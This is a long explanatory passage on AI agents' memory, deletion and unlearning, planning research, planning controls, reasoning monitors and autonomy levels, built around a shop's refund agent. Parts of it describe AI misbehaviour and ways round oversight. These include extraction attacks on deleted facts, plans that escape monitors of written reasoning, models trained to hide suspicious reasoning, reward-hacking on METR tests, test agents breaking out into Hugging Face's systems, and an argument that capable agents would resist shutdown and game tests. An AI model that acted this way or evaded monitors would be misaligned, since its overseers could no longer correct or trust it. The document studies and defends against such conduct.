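Most memory benchmarks test whether an agent can find something it was told. *LongMemEval* (2024) covers five abilities: extracting a fact, combining facts from several conversations, reasoning about time, using the newer version of a fact that has changed, and declining to answer when the conversations don't contain the answer. According to *ENGRAM* (2025), LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with about 115,000 tokens of conversation in the standard version. The older LoCoMo benchmark uses conversations between two people that are less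 than a seventh as long. *DeferMem* (2026) describes a larger LongMemEval setting with about 500 conversations and 1.5 million tokens per question.

*Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published results on LongMemEval range from 68% to 85%, depending on the provider, the model and the version of the test. It adds that every correct answer is something somebody said in the conversation. A system could therefore recall that a customer had surgery without working out that she might need help with a heavy delivery next week.

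A test of stored memory also has to prevent the model from answering from its training. The benchmark MemoryAgentBench does this in its tests of selective forgetting by making the expected answers deliberately false, according to *CMI-Mem* (2026). If a conversation first puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome and later moves it to Madrid, a system that answers "Paris" is using its training, and one that answers "Rome" has missed the update. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduced the benchmark, which also tests learning from examples during a conversation and understanding long material as a whole.

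The term "selective forgetting" overstates what this test measures, because an agent can pass by answering "Madrid" while the outdated "Rome" is still in the store. Keeping the old value is fine for a changed delivery address, but not for a medical detail that the customer wanted deleted.

Newer tests also check whether an agent uses memories when it should. *MemCalib* (2026) tests this in health, general assistance and coding, assessing each statement within a longer note separately. The shop's agent would fail if it asked about the customer's operation when she had come to buy a teapot. An agent with a higher recall score might be more likely to do this.

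### Forgetting on request

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests deletion more directly. Its benchmark, BEMULA, contains 50 artificial conversation histories with 135 requests to forget, for example, one fact, everything medical or everything from a certain period. Each history has a control version in which small talk replaces the request. Comparing the two versions helps identify systems that appear to forget a fact only because they never stored it.

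After the conversations, the researchers asked each system for the deleted fact directly and through five kinds of attack, including role-play and true-or-false guesses. They also checked whether it could still recall unrelated facts and learn new ones. The table gives the results in percent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the model.

| Memory system | Recalls facts | Forgets when asked | Keeps unrelated facts | Resists extraction |
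|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 84.4 | 26.8 | 73.3 | 27.6 |
| LightMem | 92.9 | 17.9 | 88.0 | 18.0 |
| Mem0 | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 |
| A-MEM | 80.4 | 33.0 | 59.3 | 24.7 |
| LangMem | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 |

No combination of system and model completely passed more than two of the 135 requests. This figure exaggerates how badly they did, because a request passes only if the system gets every related question right, about 15 on average. A system with a 90% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would pass only about a fifth of the requests. The separate scores are more informative but still poor.

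Much of the failure comes from the scaffold. The simplest system had no way to delete anything, so it saved the request to forget as one more message. LightMem updates and merges its notes offline, so it couldn't act on a request during the conversation. A programmer can add a delete function, but the model must still choose the right entries to delete. LangMem removed facts it hadn't been asked to remove, including a street address. It scored 20% for keeping unrelated facts, though this partly reflects poor storage, because it recalled only half of the facts in the control version.

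The results also depend on the model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, LangMem recalled 92% of facts and kept 74% of the unrelated ones. Putting the whole history in the context window also worked better with this model, which forgot 53.6% of the time when asked to, though partly because it refused too much. Of its 81 failures to keep an unrelated fact, 66 were a blanket reply that it didn't have the information.

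Replacing a fact was much easier than deleting it. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. Under attack, however, the systems often revealed the old value. A shop that tests only whether the agent uses a customer's new address would not detect that an attacker might still extract the old one.

### Removing knowledge from weights

Once someone finds an entry in a memory store, they can delete exactly that entry. A model's weights have no separate entries to delete, so a developer has to either keep the data out of training or use machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model.

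Knowledge that a model has supposedly unlearned often comes back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) reports that a few steps of further training could reverse the effect of existing methods, even when a model had been trained to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. As with the refusals described earlier, the model had learned to behave as though it lacked an ability it still had.

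The remedy was to damage a copy of the unlearned model with random noise and then train it on the undamaged model's answers. The copy learned the behaviour it was shown but not the hidden ability. At the method's strongest setting, the copy withstood further training as well as a model trained from the start on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% as much computing power to produce. The comparison comes from artificial language and arithmetic tasks, so it is uncertain how well it applies to a large commercial model.

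Filtering avoids the problem of hidden knowledge but has to happen before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering was more than ten times as durable as methods applied after training. It is poorly suited to a single customer's request, since the developer would have to retrain the model from scratch.

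The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their context window, for example through a search tool. A scaffold may therefore restore knowledge that a developer has removed from the weights. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, that tries to suppress information from both the weights and the scaffold.

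Controlling a memory store is better than controlling weights in almost every respect that matters to the shop. It is cheaper, it can target a single fact, and a search can confirm that a particular entry is gone. But deleting the entry doesn't guarantee that the agent has lost the information.

### Deleting a fact the agent has already used

By the time the customer asks for deletion, her surgery is recorded in at least four places: the original message, the note, a summary of her account that the agent wrote later, and the instructions to the courier. The most natural standard is that the agent should afterwards behave as if she had never mentioned the surgery, except that the shop may need to keep some record of what it did.

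Saleh and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They gave an agent a private code, had software build a summary from its records, and then deleted the record that contained the code. A second copy went through the same steps but never received the code. When asked one direct question, the first copy revealed the code in about two-thirds of cases and the second never did, so the code must have come from the earlier disclosure.

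The summary copied its sources word for word, so the code's survival was expected. In a variation, the researchers left no complete copy of the code, only its parts in separate records and a public rule for joining them. Three small models still reconstructed the code in 62–99% of cases.

Recovery fell to zero in the tested settings when the software removed every summary based on the deleted record, or rebuilt it from the remaining records. This requires a complete list of the links between notes and their source messages. The experiment had such a list, but many real systems may not. *Stashbird* (2026), a memory system for conversational agents, uses such links to find the affected summaries and withholds them from searches until it regenerates them. The shop can do the same if its scaffold has attached identifiers to notes from the start.

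Rebuilding the summary doesn't help with records that were never derived from the deleted message. Suppose the customer has also bought a shower stool, moved a delivery because of a hospital appointment, and asked the shop to leave heavy boxes indoors. None of these states that she had surgery, but an agent might infer it from any two of them. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, define successful forgetting for such cases. If D is the set of messages that state the fact, and each S in 𝒮 is a smallest group of other messages that implies it, then deleting the set X is enough when:

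D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S in 𝒮

The deletion must include every direct statement and at least one message from every revealing group. Any two of the customer's three records form a revealing group, so the shop would have to delete two of the three as well as her original message.

Zhang and colleagues built 456 secrets of this kind into long conversations and measured native and residual recovery. Native recovery is how often the assistant gives the answer using its own search. Residual recovery is how often the same model gives it when researchers hand it all the surviving relevant records. With one DeepSeek model, after the direct statement was gone, native recovery was 59.9% for a store that searched single messages and 24.3% for one that searched whole sessions. Residual recovery was 98.2% and 98.7%, respectively. The assistant that searched whole sessions would seem far more forgetful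 to a customer, although a better search could still find almost everything.

Deleting a few more messages would have been enough: about three on average, and never more than five. But when the model chose ten more to delete from twenty candidates, residual recovery still ranged from 39% to 76% across the systems. The search often left the revealing messages out of the candidates, because a record of a dinner, for example, may share no words with the secret it helps reveal. Every secret in the test was designed to be recoverable from surrounding messages, so these rates are not an estimate for ordinary facts, but they show that an assistant's failure to answer is weak evidence of deletion.

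I think it would be unreasonable to require the shop to delete the shower stool from her order history, which she probably wants to keep.

For ordinary facts, "deleted" can reasonably mean that the shop has removed the direct statements and everything derived from them, and has told her which related records remain. A fact that could put somebody in danger, such as the address of a refuge, would justify a wider search, even if some harmless records are lost.

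The shop has to handle the agent's past actions separately. It can't call back a courier who has already collected the kettle, and it needs a record of the refund for its accounts. It can keep the amount, the date and a neutral reason such as "collection approved", but erase the mention of surgery and ask the courier company to do the same. If the agent also marked the customer's account for free collections, that mark still affects future decisions, so the shop should remove it or ask whether she wants to keep it.

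This conflicts to some extent with keeping an audit trail. Ding and colleagues want outside commitments to remain traceable to the stored information that authorised them, which is what the customer wants erased. Keeping a reference number and the name of the rule the agent applied would preserve some accountability without the medical detail. The notice that replaces the deleted text should also be neutral, because "health information removed" would itself reveal something.

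Copies may also remain for a while outside the agent's reach. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says the company schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal obligations and chats it has already separated from the user's account. The shop should state its own period and exceptions in the requirement, and say whether any conversation has gone to a developer for training.

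To test the whole process, the shop can run two copies of the agent. In one, an invented customer explains that she has had surgery, receives a courier collection and later asks for deletion. In the other, she asks for the courier without giving a reason. Testers then start new conversations with both copies and ask about her health directly, indirectly and by guessing. They should also watch what the agents do unprompted. An agent that never mentions surgery but keeps offering this customer help with lifting may still be using the deleted fact.

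The testers also need to search the store and give the model any surviving records directly, in case the agent's own search missed them. They should check that her address and open orders are still there, so that an agent can't pass by wiping her account or refusing every question. They should also read the replies themselves, because Saleh and colleagues found that automatic scoring could record a failure to recover the secret when the model had stated it in the wrong part of the answer.

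Another check should follow a few days later, because an agent that still has the fact in an overlooked summary may write it into a new note. Saleh and colleagues tried a filter that keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of the deleted text and blocks any attempt to save exactly the same text again. It would block "had surgery in May" but not a paraphrase such as "recovering from an operation".

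## Planning: from written task lists to planning inside the model

Suppose a customer reports that three of the six glasses she ordered arrived broken, and that she moves house on Friday. The refund agent has to find the order, ask for a photograph, choose between a refund and replacements, and get a courier to the old address before she leaves it. It could take these steps in a bad order, for instance by paying the refund before anyone has seen the photograph. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines planning as choosing the steps and their order, and execution as carrying them out. An agent can fail at either, and the shop needs to know which, because a better plan doesn't help an agent that loses track of its steps halfway through.

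### Three places to find a plan

The most familiar kind of plan is text. The model writes a numbered list or works through the options in its written reasoning before it answers, and anyone with access to the text can read the plan.

A plan can also come from a routine in the scaffold. The shop's programmers might write code that prompts the model for a list of steps, sends the steps back one at a time, and requests a new list if a step fails. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) mentions a more elaborate routine, Tree of Thoughts, which explores branching possibilities through many calls to the model. The programmers decide how many branches the code explores and how far ahead it goes, so in this case they can set the planning depth. But even if they delete the routine, the model can still write its own list.

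The third kind of plan leaves no text. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls planning explicit when the plan is part of the model's output, and implicit when it exists only in the hidden activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers. The shop can't find an implicit plan in its logs and has no setting to control it.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then traced the computation using a substitute network whose parts, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had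 written any of the second line. This suggests that the model was considering rhymes before it began the line, although a model that produces one token at a time could in principle look for a rhyme only at the last word.

This alone doesn't show that the model used those features, so the researchers changed them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and the earlier words changed to suit the new ending. When they injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model wrote a line leading to "green" even though it didn't rhyme. The same intervention at any other token had no effect on the ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

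The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed some of these features, or the model sometimes improvises. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) supports the second possibility for one small model, Gemma-2-2B, which switched between planning and improvising within a single programming task.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude, so Maar and colleagues tried a simpler one on 23 models with public weights. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference to the activations at a single token. One model originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead. The method worked on models with as few as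 a billion weights.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) is more sceptical. Of the models it tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on information at the line break. The two findings are compatible, because Maar and colleagues intervened at whichever position worked best, which for many models could be the last word of the first line. But intervening there may do little more than change the sound the next line has to match, which is weaker evidence of a plan. Their better evidence comes from removing the first line and the last word of the second. The models still filled the gap with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words of the second line had been leading up to it.

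The plans in these experiments are short. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports features for a coming word, such as "accountant", that made a model write "an" rather than "a" before it. This ability grew with model size, but in rhyming couplets even the large models studied seldom planned far ahead. Choosing a rhyme seven words early is much simpler than planning a series of refunds without writing the plan down. But if an agent hasn't written a plan, the shop still can't assume it has none.

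### Plans that a program can check

PlanBench, a widely used set of planning tests, uses a program rather than human judgment to check plans. Each task describes in a formal language the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, including what must be true before each action and what the action changes. In Blocksworld, for example, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. The program goes through the plan one action at a time, rejects the plan if an action isn't possible at that point, and finally checks whether the blocks form the required stacks.

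Unlike a fixed answer key, this method can accept a valid plan that nobody had thought of. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that some calendar problems in Google's Natural Plan benchmark had several valid solutions, but the key listed only one.

Early language models did so badly on such tasks that several research groups concluded that they couldn't plan, but that conclusion is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on much harder tasks than PlanBench's. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Theirs had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains and gave the models no tools. They also repeated every task with random strings in place of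 names such as "truck", so that models couldn't rely on what the words usually mean.

| System | Tasks solved out of 360 | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, so it may have drawn on solutions from its training data. But with random names it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the other four, so recognition probably doesn't explain much of its score. Its ability was uneven, and it solved 16 of the 45 tasks about planetary rovers while an older planning program solved 34. The conventional programs needed only one processor core and often finished in seconds.

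A formal check shows only that a plan works in the world as the task describes it. The shop's couriers are sometimes late, but the task file has no rule for that, so a plan can pass the check and still fail. *PlanningBench* (2026) reports that models often understand the task but produce a plan whose parts don't fit together. A plan for the broken glasses might follow every rule about refunds, stock and couriers and still send the replacements to the customer's old address.

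### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for fifteen.

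The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the format of the test had produced much of the failure. He made three main points:

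- A full list of moves for a large tower is longer than a model's maximum output, and models sometimes stopped early and said they were doing so to save space.
- Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, and six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three.
- When he asked for a short program that prints the moves for fifteen disks, the same kinds of model did very well, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

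The objection about River Crossing was correct, and the revised Apple paper considers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It adds that the models mostly failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves lead to a solution. A drop in score as the number of pairs rises can therefore be weak evidence about planning ability.

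The output limit is a poor explanation for the Tower of Hanoi results. At Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens and twelve need about 41,000, both within the 64,000 available to the models. Stopping early does not explain illegal moves either. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error in an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time so that length would not be a constraint, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight disks.

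The short program tests whether the model knows the method. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools because they wanted to know whether the model could follow the method by itself for hundreds of steps. Both questions are reasonable, and the shop should ask the one that matches its own agent. A failure to list 255 moves by hand matters little if the agent can run code, but the Apple result is the more relevant warning if the agent has to work through 200 claims one by one.

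### How errors build up over many steps

Sinha and colleagues argue that failures like these come mostly from execution. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing *t* steps is *pᵗ*. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The number of steps that a model can complete with success rate *s* is:

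H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, this gives 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of short tasks, lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long. To complete 98% of its 100-step jobs, the shop's agent would have to get each step right about 99.98% of the time.

Real models break the assumption of independence. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which word to look up next, and asked for a running total. This took no planning, and most of the models did the first step almost perfectly. But in one set of trials, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. When the researchers put wrong totals into the earlier conversation, later answers became less accurate. Larger models had the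 same weakness, but reasoning models largely avoided it. In a single reply, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. Suppose a check after each step catches 90% of errors and the agent tries again. An error rate of 1% per step then falls to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. But this works only if the agent is likely to get the step right on the second attempt.

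Pushkin and Abbé tested OpenAI's o4-mini on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. The model got most steps right almost every time but failed on a few hard ones more than half the time. Taking a vote among several attempts didn't help, because the attempts kept producing the same wrong move. Their method, LEAD, had the model work out the next eight moves whenever its first attempts disagreed, so that the consequences could expose a bad move. With LEAD, o4-mini succeeded in 76% of runs with 13 pieces on each side, which requires 195 moves. When the scaffold gave it each step in isolation, it failed on puzzles with more than 11 pieces on each side.

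Looking ahead therefore made the model more reliable, which is another reason to doubt the proposal to reduce foresight by limiting planning depth. Outside puzzles, there are also mistakes the agent can't undo. It can recalculate a refund repeatedly, but it can't take back one that the customer has already received, so the check has to come before the payment.

### Caps on steps, time and spending

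The simplest control on planning is a cap in the scaffold that ends the run after, say, 20 tool requests. It reliably stops an agent that is stuck in a loop. But the scaffold counts requests, and one request can carry out many actions. If the agent can run code, it can write a few lines that make 32,767 moves, and the scaffold will count them as one request. A request to a tool that pays a whole list of refunds also counts as one.

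A cap on computing time or tokens works differently, because reasoning models plan by writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on some of the tasks with random names, and would presumably have solved fewer tasks with a lower limit. The cap therefore reduces what the whole system can do, but it doesn't change the model's weights, and raising the limit restores the ability.

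A spending cap can limit the cost of running the agent or, more importantly for the shop, the money the agent pays out. As with the daily refund limit, the payment software has to keep a running total across runs, because a separate cap for each run would let an agent with memory save its plan and continue in a later run. Any cap can also end a run after the payment but before the agent has marked the order as refunded. The next run may then pay again, so the software should record the payment and the refund status in one operation.

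### Approving a plan before the agent starts

The shop can require the agent to submit its plan and wait for approval. A member of staff then reviews the whole sequence, and might notice twenty $90 refunds that would each look harmless alone. This restricts which plans the agent may begin without reducing its ability to plan.

Approving a plan constrains the agent only if the scaffold checks each later action against the plan and blocks any that the plan doesn't include. Otherwise the model may do something the member of staff didn't approve. Strict checking makes the agent inflexible, which is a problem if, for example, the replacement glasses are out of stock by the time it orders them. The plan can include alternatives, such as a refund if there is no stock, and the agent can ask for new approval when none of them applies.

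Software can do part of the checking, as it does for the plans in PlanBench. The shop would have to describe its actions formally, for example that a refund requires a matching order and a photograph. The program could then reject a plan that issues a refund before those conditions are met, however persuasive the text. It would miss anything the description leaves out, such as the customer's move.

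People are better at noticing such things, but not in a plan of 200 steps. Parts that don't fit together are especially hard to spot because each line looks fine on its own. Richard and colleagues warn that having an operator present doesn't guarantee human oversight. A tired employee with forty plans to approve, for example, may miss these problems.

### Separating the planner from the executor

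The shop can also divide the work between two model calls. The planner receives the request but has no tools, so it can't make payments. The executor has tools but may use them only for the current step of the plan. If it reads a hidden instruction in an order note, it can't add a payment to the plan. The planner still receives the customer's own message, so this arrangement gives less protection against instructions she puts there.

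This division makes the agent less able to recover from errors. Much like o4-mini with isolated steps, an executor that sees one step at a time may not notice that step 12 has gone wrong, because the evidence appears at step 15. The shop can return unexpected results to the planner, but this also lets outside text reach the planner, which weakens the separation.

The label "executor" also describes a role in the scaffold. The model in that role may be the same one that wrote the plan, and it can still work out its own sequence of actions within a step. The shop has to restrict the executor's tools rather than rely on instructions that tell it to stay within its role.

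### Reading the model's written reasoning

Monitoring the written reasoning gives the shop a chance to stop a run when the text shows, for instance, an intention to split a claim, but monitoring alone prevents nothing. The value of monitoring depends on how closely the text matches the computation that produces the action.

A model's account of its reasoning sometimes doesn't match its computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as taught in schools. Their trace showed that it had instead estimated the total while working out the last digit separately. The model gave that explanation after answering, so the example is weaker evidence about reasoning that comes before an answer. But Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models wrote reasoning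 that justified it. They say newer reasoning models do this too.

The 2026 evidence suggests that written reasoning is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that the amount Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote grew roughly in proportion to the complexity of Blocksworld plans, and that the model listed which blocks it had to move first. This suggests that the model used the text to work out its plan. Sinha and colleagues' results also support this view. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't carry out even four steps in one reply without writing out its reasoning, while the reasoning version, R1, managed over 100.

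Models may not need to write down short plans. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in January 2026 that recent models could connect two or three facts without written reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026), which cites his result, estimates time horizons for models working this way. Hanna and Ameisen found that implicit planning grows with model size, which also suggests that monitors will miss more as models improve.

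The shop can therefore expect the written reasoning to reveal complicated schemes more often than simple ones. The model probably needs to write out some steps to split an $1,800 claim into twenty payments over several days, but it doesn't need to write any to approve a doubtful claim because the customer sounds angry. Suspicious reasoning is a good reason to stop a run, but clean reasoning is a weak reason to remove the refund cap.

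Users may also lack access to a model's full reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues chose Claude and DeepSeek models for most of their tests because OpenAI didn't make its reasoning models' full reasoning available. A shop that rents such a model can monitor only what the developer lets it see. Developers can also make the reasoning less reliable as evidence if they train a model to avoid suspicious reasoning, since the model may learn to omit that reasoning but still behave the same way. METR had a similar worry about models that show fewer signs of evaluation awareness.

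### Agents too dangerous to test

All these controls depend on the assumption that somebody can test the agent first. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that this assumption fails for long-term planning agents, which are systems that choose whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. They are mainly concerned with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which the goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

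1. A long-term planning agent prefers the plan that it expects to achieve most of its goal over a long period.
2. People can withhold its reward or switch it off. A sufficiently capable agent could therefore expect to achieve more by preventing them from doing so.
3. A test can give the agent a real opportunity to escape control. If the agent takes it, the test itself causes the harm.
4. A test can instead withhold any real opportunity. A sufficiently capable agent may recognise this and behave well, so good behaviour proves little.
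5. No test of such an agent is therefore both safe and informative.
6. Developers shouldn't build systems whose safety they can't establish when the possible harm is catastrophic. Governments should therefore prohibit sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and control the resources needed to build them.

One objection to the second premise is that training a model with rewards doesn't necessarily make it pursue reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, which might be a habit of finishing tasks or of pleasing the user. Developers can't yet read a model's goals from its weights, so neither side can settle the question by inspecting the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating in METR's tests shows that a model can learn to pursue a high score instead of doing the task, but cheating on a programming problem is very different from resisting shutdown. Cohen and colleagues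 can reply that they don't need to show that every such agent would resist, because the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to build one.

The choice between the third and fourth premises may also be too stark. Testers could study weaker versions of an agent, make a false opportunity hard to distinguish from a real one, or look for plans in the activations. Each method gives some information at moderate risk, but not yet enough to refute the argument. A weaker version may lack the tendency that matters, and a more capable agent will be better at spotting a false opportunity. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in the activations for only about half of their poems, and those plans covered one line of verse.

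Recent events make the third premise more plausible than it may have seemed in 2024. Richard and colleagues point to failures in OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluation programmes, which the companies disclosed in July 2026. Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test was supposed to be contained but did harm outside, although the agents weren't necessarily long-term planners in the sense the argument uses.

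The sixth premise is the hardest to put into practice, because regulators would have to recognise a "sufficiently capable" agent without testing it. Cohen and colleagues propose judging by the resources used to build it, such as computing power. These can be measured, but a resource threshold will include some harmless systems and miss dangerous ones built with fewer resources. A ban would also prevent any good such agents could do, and it would have little effect on a country that didn't join it.

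Even if the argument succeeds, much of the engineering view still holds. Not building a system is the most complete form of leaving out a component, and this control doesn't require measuring the finished product. The argument applies to agents that could defeat the people testing them, which are very different from a refund agent with a capped payment tool. But the shop can't determine on its own whether the model it rents is capable of this. It can clear the agent's notes after every conversation and end each run after 20 steps, while any tendency to pursue a goal over months would come from the developer's training.

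## Autonomous action: levels, permissions and human approval

The refund agent could remember the customer, plan the right steps and still pay the wrong person. The shop has to decide which steps the agent may take without someone checking them first. It could use the same model to help staff make every decision or to settle claims overnight without them.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that autonomy need not grow as models improve, because a developer can choose how often the agent involves the user even when the model, tools and environment stay the same. For example, a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action or let a weak one run alone on a simple task.

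They use "agency" to mean the capacity to form an intention to act and carry it out, and distinguish it from autonomy. An agent's tools limit its agency. An agent that can only use a calculator, but does so all day in the background, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency but less autonomy.

They name their five levels after the user's role. To illustrate the levels, they imagine asking the same agent at each one for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

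| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises documents while the user does the research | Direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does some of the tasks | Edit the plan, do other tasks, take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice on the way | Comment, pause the agent, request changes |
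| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approve, reject, supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report and works around every obstacle | Read the log or switch the agent off |

Level 1 suits work where mistakes have serious consequences, or where the user wants to learn a skill. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of level 5 outweigh its benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions, such as an agent in a closed environment, or a task so complex that the user's interventions would make the result worse.

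The shop would have trouble giving its agent a single autonomy level because the agent looks up orders without asking anyone, needs a sign-off for refunds between $100 and $500, and hands larger claims to a colleague. A separate level for each type of action would be more useful.

Another problem is that Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in the shop is the customer. An agent that keeps asking her to confirm her refund would therefore have low autonomy, even if no member of staff ever saw the claim. When the shop assesses the agent's autonomy, it has to count the involvement of the people responsible for the money.

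### The same model with and without approval

Feng and colleagues say that autonomy is a design decision, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers a test of that claim. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes two ways of running the agent. Under the original default settings, it asked for approval before every command and file change. Some developers instead used a setting that skips all permission checks. The same model would stop at its first command under the default settings and perhaps work to the end with the checks off. Since the weights and tools are identical, at least this part of autonomy is a design decision.

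The comparison also shows that "autonomy" can refer to three different amounts. Designed autonomy is how much the settings let the agent do without a person. Sustainable autonomy is how much it can do alone at an acceptable error rate. Granted autonomy is how much people let it do alone in practice. Skipping the permission checks raises designed autonomy but not sustainable autonomy. If the model proposes a harmful command once in a thousand steps, it will do so with or without the checks, but without them nobody has a chance to refuse the command.

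Users can also override the developer's decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule exempting some commands from approval, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. A cautious default is therefore weak evidence of how much autonomy the agent has in use.

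Safin and Balta's *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) objects to treating autonomy and agency as independent. It defines agency as what a system can perceive and affect, which is closer to the access the shop gives its agent. When people check less, they correct fewer errors, so a highly autonomous agent should have access only to what it can handle reliably by itself. This view is compatible with most of what Feng and colleagues say. The shop can switch off approvals without changing anything else, but it would be unwise to do so before testing how the agent performs alone.

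### Certificates and assisted tests

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. Each certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. An outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would issue the certificates.

To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The issuer would run its own private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it, though minor updates could go through faster. Other developers could read the certificate before combining agents from different companies, since a team of only level 1 agents, for example, would do nothing but wait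 for instructions.

A low autonomy level doesn't make an agent safe. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that succeeds only after a user clicks "approve". The second agent has a lower level, but the risk is much the same if users approve easily.

The proposed test for awarding a level has a more serious flaw. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches the required success rate. If it fails, they add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it succeeds, and assign its level according to the help it needed.

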